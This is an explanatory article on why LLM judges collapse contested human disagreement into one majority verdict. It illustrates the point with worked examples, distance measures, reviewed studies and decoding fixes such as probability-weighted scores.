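# Why LLM judges give one majority answer on contested questions, and which fixes help

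## What a single verdict leaves out

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, compares or labels texts in place of human raters. Developers mostly use LLM judges to evaluate other language models, because human ratings are slow and expensive and no simple program can check whether an answer is helpful or a summary coherent. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers to a question or calls a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer, and in reference-guided grading, the prompt also contains a reference solution. The paper found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another, and proposed LLM judges as a scalable substitute for human ratings.

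The use of LLM judges has since spread well beyond chatbots. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) lists proposals to use them in scientific peer review, the grading of student work, hiring and content moderation. Many questions in these areas have no single right answer. One of the paper's examples is a grader that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT. Its rubric relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" that different political traditions understand differently.

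A contested item is one on which competent human raters disagree substantially, and not only because of carelessness. LLM judges usually still return a single verdict on such an item (one score, label or winner), with no record of how divided the judgment was.

### From the raters to the reported answer

Suppose that 100 people compare answer A with answer B, and that 60 prefer A while 40 prefer B. Ratings this dense do exist: Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measure judges against ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human labels for each of its language-inference questions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, write the human distribution, meaning the share of raters behind each option $i$, as

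$$p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[y_j = i],$$

where $N$ is the number of raters, $y_j$ is the choice of rater $j$, and the indicator equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For the running item, $p = (0.6, 0.4)$.

Disagreement among these 100 people can be lost at four points on the way to the judge's answer. The first is labeling, where dataset builders commonly keep only the most frequent choice as the "gold label". This turns $(0.6, 0.4)$ into $(1, 0)$, the same label a 99-to-1 item gets. The loss is larger with more than two options. Li and colleagues give the example of human shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Scored against the gold label, a judge that picks the second option and a judge that picks the third make the same error, though three times as many people chose the second.

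Developers tune most models on comparisons between responses (preference tuning), and this training may concentrate a model's probabilities on fewer answers than people give. The prompt also typically requires a single winner, which leaves no room for a reply like "most people would pick A, but many would pick B".

The last point is the read-out. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each token that could express a verdict, and a softmax function converts these scores into probabilities:

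$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

This $q$ is the judge distribution. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token, reports A both when $q$ is $(0.6, 0.4)$ and when it is $(0.99, 0.01)$.

Whether an evaluator can recover the division depends on which of the four causes is responsible. If the division is lost only in the read-out, printing the probabilities will recover it. But if tuning has already pushed $q$ to $(0.99, 0.01)$, the probabilities will show near-certainty instead.

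Verdict collapse means that the judge distribution is much more concentrated on one option than the human distribution for the same item. Researchers can estimate the judge distribution from token probabilities or from repeated runs, and the two estimates may differ. For example, a judge with token probabilities $q = (0.6, 0.4)$ produces A on essentially every run under greedy decoding. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that token probabilities, sampled answers and percentages that a model states in words are not interchangeable.

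### What evaluators do with the verdict

Evaluators combine verdicts into a win rate, the share of items on which a system's answer wins, or a prevalence estimate, the share of outputs that a judge labels toxic. A content filter uses each label to allow or suppress the text. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes these uses with a cutoff $\tau$. An item counts as toxic if the probability of a "toxic" rating is at least $\tau$, and the choice of $\tau$ is a policy decision.

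If B in the running item means "toxic", a platform with a cutoff of 0.5 lets the text through, and a more cautious platform with a cutoff of 0.3 suppresses it. If a judge that always answers A replaces the raters, the share for B falls to zero, and the text passes whatever positive cutoff a platform sets.

Developers also use verdicts to train other models. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), gpt-oss-120b labeled the training data for a pairwise judge, and that judge then provided the training signal for other models on tasks without checkable answers. If the original labels omit disagreement among people, no later step can recover it from those labels.

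### Measuring the gap

Two distance measures recur in this literature. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|.$$

The total variation distance between two distributions is the share of probability that must move to make them equal. If 60% of raters choose A and 40% choose B, a judge that always answers A is at a distance of $\tfrac{1}{2}(|0.6-1| + |0.4-0|) = 0.4$ from the raters.

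Jensen-Shannon distance compares both distributions with their midpoint $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$:

$$d_{\mathrm{JS}}(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i}.$$

Here $m = (0.8, 0.2)$, and the two KL terms are about 0.105 and 0.223. Their mean is 0.164, and its square root, the distance, is about 0.40. The distance ranges from 0 to about 0.83 with natural logarithms and from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms, which give 0.49 for the same item. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask researchers to state the base and whether they report the distance or its square, the divergence.

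On 100 items like this one, the always-A judge answers A every time, although 4,000 of the raters' 10,000 votes went to B.

Whether that is an error depends on the question. If an evaluator wants to know which answer would win a vote, the judge is right every time, and its prevalence estimate at a cutoff of 0.5 has no bias at all. If the evaluator wants to know how people regard the two answers, 40 percent of the evidence is missing. Agreement scores don't distinguish these cases well, as a little arithmetic on the running item shows:

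| Judge distribution (A, B) | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon | Agreement with majority label | Agreement with a random rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.0) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 100% | 60% |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 90% | 58% |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0 | 0 | 60% | 52% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 50% | 50% |
| (0.0, 1.0) | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0% | 40% |

The judge that reproduces the raters' distribution exactly scores worse on both agreement columns than the judge that always answers A, if it answers by sampling from that distribution. Two randomly drawn raters agree about 52 percent of the time, so the always-A judge agrees with people more often than people agree among themselves. A judge can therefore reach a human-level agreement rate, like the one Zheng and colleagues found, even if it always gives the majority answer on contested items.

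A small distance can also be misleading. On this item, a judge that tosses a coin is only 0.10 away from the raters, even though its answer carries no information about which option people prefer.

### Consensus, uniformity and noise

Writers on LLM judges use "consensus" to mean the majority answer among human raters, the answer one judge gives most often (its modal verdict), or agreement among several judge models. On the running item, the human majority is A. A judge may still put 95 percent of its probability on B, collapsing onto the minority's answer. Five models may also all answer B, but a reader who saw only that agreement would learn nothing about the 60 people who chose A.

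In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) separately measured agreement among models, among humans, and between the two. They had five models and three human raters per item score answers to everyday questions in Indian languages. On linguistic acceptability, a subjective criterion, the models' scores correlated with one another about as much as the humans' did (0.356 and 0.357), but model scores correlated with human scores at only 0.207. On task quality, which raters could check against explicit requirements, the correlation between models and humans rose to 0.418, against 0.474 among the humans. So agreement among models is decent evidence of agreement with people when a criterion is checkable, but much weaker evidence when it is subjective. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that agreement among judges on a contested principle could even be worse than disagreement,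 because it creates the illusion that only one reading is correct.

Collapse on one item is also different from giving every item the same label. A judge could answer A on 60 of the 100 items and B on the other 40, and never change its answer to any of them. Its overall tally would match the 60 to 40 vote, but it would have collapsed on every item. Its average total variation distance would be 0.48, worse than that of the judge that always answers A. The opposite fault is a judge whose scores barely vary from item to item. Mukherjee and colleagues found this on a set of health questions, where the median untuned judge's scores had less than half the spread of the human scores. Their finding is about variation across items, so it doesn't establish how divided the raters were on any one item.

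Random variation between a judge's runs can look like human disagreement even when the two are unrelated. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two small OpenAI models 29 pairs of closely matched answers and asked for a verdict on each pair 50 times, with the order of the answers shuffled. The flip rate, the share of runs that depart from the judge's most frequent verdict on an item, averaged 13.6 percent. The median was only 4 percent for one model and 6 percent for the other, but verdicts on a few items were split almost evenly. A judge that matched the human split on the running item would flip 40 percent of the time, but that rate alone would not show that the judge had captured the human split, since the order of the answers might have caused the flips. Yagubyan compared the judges with themselves and with each other, not with human raters.

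Noise also depends on the sampling temperature, a parameter that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities before the software draws an answer. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automated essay scoring, attributes between 38 and 100 percent of the variance between repeated runs to temperature, depending on the judge. An evaluator can therefore change a judge's spread without learning anything more about the raters. Noise does not explain most of the difference between models, however. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the scores of three judge models differed two to four times as much as one judge's scores did over ten runs.

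Human ratings contain noise too. Guerdan and colleagues separate real differences of interpretation from inattention and from the effect of forced choice, where a rater who finds both options reasonable must still pick one. If all 100 raters would accept either answer but each picks A six times in ten, the result is about 60 to 40 even though no two raters disagree. Asking raters to mark every option they find reasonable would distinguish this case from real disagreement. The running item assumes the simpler case, in which 60 people think A is better and 40 think B is.

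### What a judge could report instead

Preserving disagreement can mean several things, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the main ones. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population does, so on the running item it answers A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Someone has to choose the population first, and a harmful opinion that is common in it will be common in the model's output.

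Under Overton pluralism, a model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the political term for the range of acceptable opinion. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population agree with it. A judge following this approach would report that there is a reasonable case for both A and B, and would not need to know what share of people favor each. The boundary is hard to draw, because a window that is too wide makes fringe views look as credible as the others.

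A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a standpoint the user specifies, such as a culture, a profession or an ethical school. A judge that answers A by default could still meet this standard if it answered B when asked to judge as the 40 dissenters would. The risk is that the model stereotypes the people whose standpoint it takes.

Because the aims differ, no single distance can test them all. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical item on which people choose three answers in shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while a model predicts 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, even though the model leaves out an answer that one person in ten chose, and for the Overton aim that omission may be the whole failure. A prediction of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 is exactly as far away but keeps all three answers. Jensen-Shannon distance separates the two predictions (about 0.20 against 0.08),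 but neither value shows which answer is missing.

Pooling people together can hide even more. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's constructed cases, two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model attributes each group's view to the other. The actual and predicted distributions are both $(0.5, 0.5)$ when pooled, so the distance between them is zero, even though it is 0.6 within each group.

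## How far judges narrow human disagreement

To show verdict collapse, a researcher needs to compare the distribution of human verdicts on an item with the distribution of the judge's verdicts on the same item. Few datasets have enough human labels per item to do this, and few experiments record enough of the judge's behavior. Most published comparisons therefore use a substitute for one of the distributions, such as the votes of several different judges or the mean of the human scores, which limits what they can show.

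### Nine judges and 100 raters

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, made the most direct comparison, with nine models from seven developers and 1,000 items from ChaosNLI. Each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the answer is one of three labels: the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Kohli ranked the items by the Shannon entropy of their 100 human labels,

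$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

which is 0 when all raters agree and 1.58 bits when the three labels are equally popular. (The running item, with its 60-to-40 split, comes to 0.97 bits.) The sample has equal numbers of items with low, medium and high entropy.

Each judge labeled each item once, at temperature 0 (greedy decoding). The nine verdicts together form a distribution. If seven judges answer "entailment" and two answer "neutral", for example, the panel's shares are 0.78, 0.22 and 0. Kohli measured the total variation distance between these shares and the human ones. The mean distance was 0.192 on the least divided third of the items, 0.261 on the middle third and 0.345 on the most divided third. Kohli takes this as a sign that the judges converge on one label where people choose several different ones.

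Part of the pattern would appear even if the judges didn't converge, because nine votes are a small sample. If each vote were an independent draw from the human distribution, nine votes still couldn't match a 60-to-40 split exactly, and their average distance from the human distribution would be larger when people were more divided. The table compares this average distance with the distance for a panel in which all nine judges pick the most popular label.

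| Human shares | Nine votes drawn at random | Nine votes for the top label |
|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

With three labels, the random miss never goes much above 0.19. The panel's distance of 0.345 on the most divided third of items is far above this, and with 333 items in that group, chance is not a plausible explanation. But the random miss grows by 0.07 or 0.08 between an 80-to-20 item and a three-way split, so it could account for about half of the rise from 0.192 to 0.345. The distance on the most divided items is therefore better evidence of a real gap than the rise is.

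A panel of LLM judges can be far from the human raters either because its votes are too concentrated or because they are spread widely enough but over the wrong labels. Comparing how often judges and raters would be unanimous shows whether the votes are too concentrated. Kohli reports that at least 80 percent of the raters agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items. On each of the other 821, nine raters drawn at random would all give the same label at most 13 percent of the time, since $0.8^9 \approx 0.134$. Even if raters were always unanimous on the 179 clearer items, panels of nine would be unanimous on at most about 289 items. This is a high upper bound, because nine raters would all agree on a 60-to-40 item only about 1 percent of the time. The nine LLM judges were unanimous on 319 items, so their votes are more concentrated than people's, whatever the sampling error in the distances.

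Judges also sometimes favor a different label than people do. On 51 items, no judge chose the human majority's label, and 36 of those items were in the most divided third. On average, 35 percent of the raters supported the answer that the panel gave instead. In 29 of the 51 cases, all nine judges gave the same answer, so an evaluator who saw only the panel's votes could not have known that more people preferred another label. About half of these errors were "contradiction" verdicts, although that was the majority label on only 16.5 percent of all items. A shared lean toward one label adds to the total variation distance, but it is separate from how widely the votes spread.

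The wording of the task may also add to it. Kohli's prompt used the technical terms "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", while crowdsourcing tasks often use everyday phrases like "definitely true". Kohli chose the technical terms because models see them in training. Several other prompts had little effect on how the judges' errors coincided, but Kohli did not report the distances under those prompts.

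The panel did partly reflect human disagreement. At least one judge dissented on 681 of the 1,000 items, and the panel's entropy rose with the raters' entropy, though only weakly (a rank correlation of 0.30). The panel matched the human majority 91 percent of the time when the judges were unanimous, but only 63 percent when any of them dissented. A split panel is therefore a usable sign that an item may be contested, but a poor guide to what share of people hold each view.

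The majority label was "entailment" on 476 of the 1,000 items, so a judge that always gave that answer would have been wrong 52 percent of the time. The nine actual judges were wrong on 28 to 36 percent of items, so none of them could have been repeating one label. All nine would have passed a check that a judge uses every available label, but their verdicts on the same item varied too little.

### Scores for open-ended requests

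Language inference is a narrow task with three fixed answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied requests closer to what people ask of chatbots, such as a motto for a web page or a short product description. The paper is better known for finding that different models write similar texts, but it also includes a large set of human ratings. For each of 50 prompts, 25 people scored each of 15 responses from 1 to 5, for a total of 18,750 ratings. People also made 12,500 comparisons between pairs of responses, with 25 people judging each pair.

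Jiang and colleagues then scored the same responses with three kinds of system. For 56 language models, the score was the probability the model assigned to the response. Another six systems were reward models, which output a number for use in training other models. Only the remaining four were LLM judges in the usual sense, among them GPT-4o and versions of Prometheus, a model built for evaluation. The researchers correlated each system's scores with the mean of the 25 human scores. For all three kinds of system, the correlation was lower on responses that divided the raters, and on responses of similar average quality, than on the full set.

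This might look like evidence that judges handle contested items badly, but a narrower range of human scores would also lower the correlation. Suppose a judge's score is a straight-line function of the human mean plus an error that has the same size on every item. If $b$ is the slope, $s$ the standard deviation of the human means and $\sigma$ that of the error, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{bs}{\sqrt{b^2s^2 + \sigma^2}}.$$

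If $r$ is 0.6 on the full set and the human means in a subset have half the spread, then $r$ on the subset is about 0.35. The correlation falls because the human means vary less, even though the judge is just as accurate.

Jiang and colleagues deliberately narrowed the range of scores in the similar-quality subsets by removing responses with unusually high or low scores. The range is also narrower in the high-disagreement subsets, though less visibly. For these, the researchers chose the responses whose 25 ratings had the highest entropy, which on a scale from 1 to 5 favors responses with a mean near the middle. If raters use all five scores equally, for example, the mean is 3. The mean is also less precise when ratings are scattered. With scores spread evenly from 1 to 5, the standard error of a mean of 25 ratings is about 0.28, compared with 0.10 if the ratings have a standard deviation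 of half a point. The narrower range and the less precise means both lower the correlation for any judge, however good. The smallest subset, the top 2 percent of 750 responses, had only 15 responses, too few for a stable correlation.

The comparison data have a further complication. Jiang and colleagues scored the disagreement over a pair as

$$P_{\text{disagree}} = 1 - \frac{\max(C_1, C_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}C_{\text{tie}}}{C_{\text{total}}},$$

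where $C_1$ and $C_2$ count the raters who prefer each response and $C_{\text{tie}}$ counts those who find them equal. The running item would score 0.4, and an even split scores 0.5, the maximum. But if all 25 raters call the pair a tie, it also scores 0.5, although nobody disagrees with anybody. So a subset with high scores can mix pairs that divide people with pairs to which they are indifferent, and the two call for different verdicts from a judge.

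Jiang and colleagues found the same drop when they selected the subsets in other ways, so it doesn't depend on one cutoff. But a restricted range could still explain the drop unless those checks also held the spread of the human means constant. A better test would match contested and uncontested responses on their mean scores, or measure the size of the judge's errors instead of a correlation.

Even a clean drop in correlation wouldn't measure collapse. Suppose every rater gives one response a 3, while half the raters give another a 1 and the other half give it a 5. Both have a mean of 3. A judge that scores both at 3 matches the human means perfectly, but its scores don't show that people disagreed about the second response. Jiang and colleagues used means because they were concerned with training, where a reward model may score one response well above another although people like the two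 equally on average, and the trained model then learns to favor the first. That is a real fault in how a judge ranks responses, but a judge could correct it without reporting how people divide.

### Cases on which judges disagree with each other

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected verdicts from 21 LLM judges on 50,013 pairs of responses. Each judge chose the better response overall and also compared the two on 87 attributes, such as conciseness, humor and specificity. Having more of an attribute doesn't necessarily make a response better. Seven people then judged 23 of the pairs, including 21 on which the models disagreed and two controls.

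In these cases, the judges usually split almost evenly on which response was better overall. Their many agreement scores of 1.000 are for the attributes, though they could be mistaken for collapse when compared with the people's lower scores. The table gives some of the overall votes, in the order A, B and no clear choice.

| Question about the pair | 21 judges | 7 people |
|---|---|---|
| Home workout advice: better overall | 10 / 11 / 0 | 1 / 6 / 0 |
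| Greeting addressed to Obi-Wan Kenobi: better overall | 12 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 6 / 1 |
| Choosing a stand mixer: better overall | 10 / 11 / 0 | 3 / 3 / 1 |
| Choosing a stand mixer: more concise | 15 / 0 / 6 | 7 / 0 / 0 |
| Rewriting a sentence: more persuasive | 20 / 0 / 1 | 5 / 2 / 0 |
| Describing one's hobbies: funnier | 0 / 15 / 6 | 3 / 3 / 1 |

For the first two pairs, the people agreed with one another more than the judges did. A user had greeted the chatbot as Obi-Wan Kenobi. Response A pointed out that the chatbot was an AI, while response B replied as Obi-Wan. All six people who made a choice preferred response B, but 12 of the 21 judges preferred response A. A similar difference appears for a question about what an artist would paint first and for an explanation of the kilowatt-hour.

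Cao and colleagues picked these cases because the judges disagreed on them, so the overall splits don't show how often judges divide in general. In the full collection, two judges chose the same winner 74 percent of the time, and on 23 percent of the pairs at least a third of the judges with a definite verdict were in the minority. Different models therefore don't always agree on questions of preference, but the full collection has no comparable human votes, so we can't tell whether people would have divided more.

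The attribute comparisons come closer to the pattern that collapse would produce. In the last row of the table, one response listed cycling, hiking and drawing, and the other "Climbing, pottery, knitting, alcohol." Fifteen judges found the second funnier and none found the first funnier, while the people split three to three. On persuasiveness, 20 judges agreed, while two of the seven people dissented. Such cases were rare, because people disagreed little about the attributes in the first place. On the contested pairs, any two people who both made a choice agreed on 93 percent of the attribute comparisons. The majority of the judges matched the majority of the people on every comparison except the humor one, or 54 of 55.

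The judges' perfect scores also depend on which answers are counted. Cao and colleagues asked the judges about each attribute twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and kept an answer only if it stayed the same. On conciseness in the stand mixer case, this rule excludes six of the 21 judges, and the remaining 15 agree perfectly. When the researchers counted "no clear direction" as an answer and corrected for chance, the judges agreed less on attributes than on the overall winner (0.425 against 0.491). So the judges agree closely on the direction of a difference when they find one, but much less on whether there is a difference.

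The judges' majority and the human majority chose the same overall winner in 13 of the 22 cases that had a human majority. Those 13 include both control cases, where people were unanimous. On the contested cases, the two majorities matched in 11 of 20, about what a coin toss would give. With only seven people per case, though, the human majority is itself uncertain, and in three of the nine mismatches a single vote separated the two sides. The match rate also compares only winners, so it doesn't measure collapse, which concerns the spread of judgments.

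### Legal questions with an option for doubt

A task that let the models decline to choose provides evidence in the other direction. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 220 U.S. Supreme Court opinions. Three annotators with legal training answered 14 questions about the philosophy behind each opinion, such as whether its author followed the text of a law or its purpose. The possible answers were two opposing tendencies and "Unknown/Hard to Say". The researchers kept all three annotators' answers, and two annotators agreed on average 69 percent of the time.

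All ten models in the experiment chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous. The share of these answers rose again when all three annotators gave different answers. The models also had trouble with largely the same questions as the annotators. People agreed least on whether an opinion favored formal or substantive equality (51 percent of the time), and the models agreed with people on that question only 48 percent of the time. The five questions on which people agreed most were also the ones on which models and people agreed most.

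The models' behavior suggests that judges have some information about which questions divide people, but the design makes the size of the effect hard to interpret. With three annotators and three options, three different answers always include one "Unknown/Hard to Say", and a two-to-one split may include it too. The models may therefore have responded to opinions that contain little evidence on the question, which a human annotator would also mark as unclear. The instructions allowed "Unknown/Hard to Say" both when an opinion had no relevant evidence and when the evidence was evenly balanced. To separate these cases, one would have to check whether the models still hesitated when looking only at questions where the annotators split between the two opposing tendencies.

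Answering "hard to say" also doesn't preserve the division among annotators. If two annotators label an opinion textualist and the third labels it purposive, a model that always answers "Unknown/Hard to Say" is at the maximum distance of 1 from them, because none of them gave that answer. On the running item, "hard to say" would give the evaluator a useful reason to be careful, but it wouldn't show that 60 people preferred A.

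### Collapse in the verdict and collapse behind it

On average, a single judge in Kohli's experiment was at least as far from the human raters as the panel of nine was, because the distance from the human distribution to the average of nine distributions is never larger than the average of the nine separate distances. Each judge put its whole vote on one label, so on the most divided third of items, an evaluator who uses one of these judges gets an average gap of at least 0.345 from the raters.

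A single human rater would also leave a gap, because one vote can't show a split, so the number alone doesn't show a fault in the models. The problem is replacing 100 raters with one judge and treating its answer as a summary of theirs. The unanimous panels are stronger evidence of narrowing, since nine human raters would have disagreed with each other more often than the nine models did. The evidence therefore supports the view that a single judge's verdict hides disagreement and that a panel of different judges partly narrows it, at least on language inference.

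None of these experiments measured how one judge's probabilities were spread across the possible answers. Kohli recorded a label at temperature 0, and Cao and colleagues recorded each judge's overall verdict on each pair only once, so we can't tell from these results whether a judge was nearly undecided or nearly certain.

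## Reading off the most likely verdict

The first explanation for verdict collapse is that the model's probabilities do reflect the division among people, but greedy decoding discards it.

### From logits to a verdict

With two possible verdicts, the softmax function depends only on the gap between their logits:

$$q_A = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_A-z_B)}}.$$

Greedy decoding keeps the sign of this gap and drops its size.

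| Logit gap, $z_A - z_B$ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Greedy verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.49 | A |
| 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |
| 4.60 | 0.99 | 0.01 | A |

The second row matches the raters on the running item. A low sampling temperature has nearly the same effect as greedy decoding. The software divides each logit by the temperature before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 0.1, the gap between the logits grows from 0.41 to 4.1, and the probability of A rises from 0.60 to 0.98.

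There is a good reason to expect a useful distribution behind the verdict. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Its loss on each token (the cross-entropy) is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that texts about the running item continue with A 60 percent of the time and with B 40 percent of the time. A model that gives A the probability $q$ then has an average loss of

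$$L(q) = -0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q).$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.67, when $q = 0.6$. At $q = 0.99$ it is 1.85, because each B adds a large loss. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) relies on the loss being lowest at the true probabilities when it uses a model's probabilities in their place. The guarantee holds only for a model flexible enough to fit any distribution, and few texts record many people's verdicts on the same item. But a model that has read many similar arguments could still learn roughly how often people take each side.

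### The case for the mode

Greedy decoding is the right rule for some purposes. Suppose a judge earns one point for matching a randomly chosen rater's answer and nothing otherwise. Answer $i$ then earns $p_i$ points on average, so the best single answer is the one with the largest share. *TRACT* (2025), a paper on training LLM judges to give numerical scores, describes standard decoding as implicitly minimizing this kind of error, in which every wrong answer is equally bad.

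The rule can fail when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose A means "harmless" and B means "toxic", with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If suppressing a harmless text has a loss of 1 and letting a toxic one through has a loss of 2, then answering A has an expected loss of $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$, while answering B has an expected loss of $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$. So B is the better decision even though A is more likely.

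On a rating scale, errors also differ in size. Lukasik and colleagues give the example of a keyboard review for which a model puts a probability of 0.3 on one star, 0.3 on three stars and 0.4 on five. The best guess depends on how the evaluator measures error:

| Guess | Chance of an exact match | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (mode) | 40% | 1.80 | 6.00 |
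| 3 (median) | 30% | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| 3.2 (mean) | 0% | 1.44 | 2.76 |

In experiments by Lukasik and colleagues, the mean or median of 16 sampled answers was more accurate than greedy decoding, but the gain was small for larger models. When models rated the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5, the typical (root mean squared) error fell from 1.078 to 1.028 for the smallest of three versions of Google's PaLM-2, and from 0.628 to 0.610 for the largest. On Amazon star ratings, the largest model's average error fell only from 0.294 to 0.291. Lukasik and colleagues note that larger models sometimes had less spread in their predictions. When nearly all the probability is on one answer, the mode and the mean are almost the same, so using the mean can improve accuracy only slightly.

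### Probability-weighted scores

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, proposed an early way for judges to use the probabilities. Their score is the average of the possible scores $s_i$, each weighted by its probability:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i p(s_i)\, s_i.$$

Liu and colleagues had noticed that on some tasks a judge gives most texts the same digit, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and that whole-number scores leave many texts tied. GPT-4 did not provide token probabilities at the time, so they estimated them from 20 sampled scores. On a set of news summaries, weighting the scores by these probabilities raised GPT-4's rank correlation with human ratings only from 0.502 to 0.514 on Spearman's measure. The correlation fell from 0.446 to 0.418 on Kendall's measure, which counts the pairs of summaries that the judge and humans put in the same order. They attribute the fall to the way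 Kendall's measure handles ties, which raises the correlation for a judge that gives many of them.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mode with the weighted mean much more widely. The judges were GPT-4o and three smaller open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B). Each judge scored responses one at a time from 1 to 9, scored two responses together, and named the better of two, both with and without writing an explanation before the verdict. They were tested on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of a better and a worse response in four categories, and MT-Bench, which has human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. A judge earned one point for the right winner and half a point for a tie.

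The mean beat the mode in 92 of 120 cases, which covered every combination of four judges, three formats, two kinds of prompt and five sets of comparisons. The table gives results for responses scored one at a time without an explanation. The last two columns show how often the mode produced a tie and how accurate the mean was on those ties.

| Judge and dataset | Accuracy of mode | Accuracy of mean | Ties under mode | Accuracy of mean on those ties |
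|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 80.5% | 83.2% | 21% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 71.9% | 81.5% | 45% | 71% |

Nearly all of the mean's gain over the mode comes from breaking ties. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the mode scores half a point on each tie, while the mean scores an average of 0.72 on the same pairs. These ties make up 17 percent of the pairs, so breaking them accounts for about 3.7 of the total gain of 4.0 percentage points. When the mode picked a winner, it was about as accurate as the mean. Rounding the mean to a whole number removed most of its advantage. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 85.2 percent on RewardBench and to 80.2 percent on MT-Bench, slightly below the mode.

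When a judge only names the better of two responses, the mean and the mode of a single run always pick the same winner. The gain from using the mean comes from combining two runs with the responses in opposite orders. Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.90 when A comes first and 0.45 when A comes second. The most likely verdicts are A in the first run and B in the second, which makes a tie, but A's average probability is 0.675, so A wins. The order of the responses caused the conflict, and the probabilities help resolve it by showing which verdict was stronger.

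The probabilities therefore contain information that the most likely verdict leaves out. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found in *JudgeMoE* that scores computed from the full distribution usually outperform scores based on the most likely token. But a score can rank responses more finely without accurately showing how people divide.

### Comparisons that divide people

The accuracy results provide little evidence about contested items. On MT-Bench, Wang, Zhang and Choi computed accuracy only on the 1,132 of 1,814 comparisons for which every rater chose the same winner. Some of those were unanimous only because they had a single rater, as only 961 of the 1,814 had more than one. RewardBench has one verified label for each pair. The gain shows that the probabilities help a judge find the better response when the human labels agree.

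Squared error is more informative, because the researchers computed it on all 1,814 comparisons and used the average human vote as the target. In the running example, the target would be 0.6. A judge that predicted a certain win for A would have a squared error of 0.16, and a judge that predicted 0.6 would have an error of zero. Using the mean instead of the mode reduced the average squared error from 0.145 to 0.097 for GPT-4o and from 0.142 to 0.104 for Llama-3.1-8B.

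However, a judge that makes mistakes can reduce its squared error by hedging, even if raters never disagree. Suppose raters are always unanimous and a judge picks their winner 80 percent of the time. If the judge is always certain, its squared error is 0.20. If it always gives its pick a probability of 0.8, the error falls to 0.16. The MT-Bench averages mix contested and uncontested comparisons, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from human disagreement.

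The mean also has a more basic limit: it is still one number. Suppose a judge puts a probability of 0.45 on a score of 4, 0.15 on 3 and 0.40 on 2. The mode is 4, and the mean is

$$0.45 \times 4 + 0.15 \times 3 + 0.40 \times 2 = 3.05.$$

A second judge that puts a probability of 0.05 on a score of 4 and 0.95 on a score of 3 also has a mean of 3.05. The first distribution describes a response that divides opinion, and the second describes one that almost everyone finds mediocre. Their standard deviations are 0.92 and 0.22, a difference that is lost when only the mean is reported.

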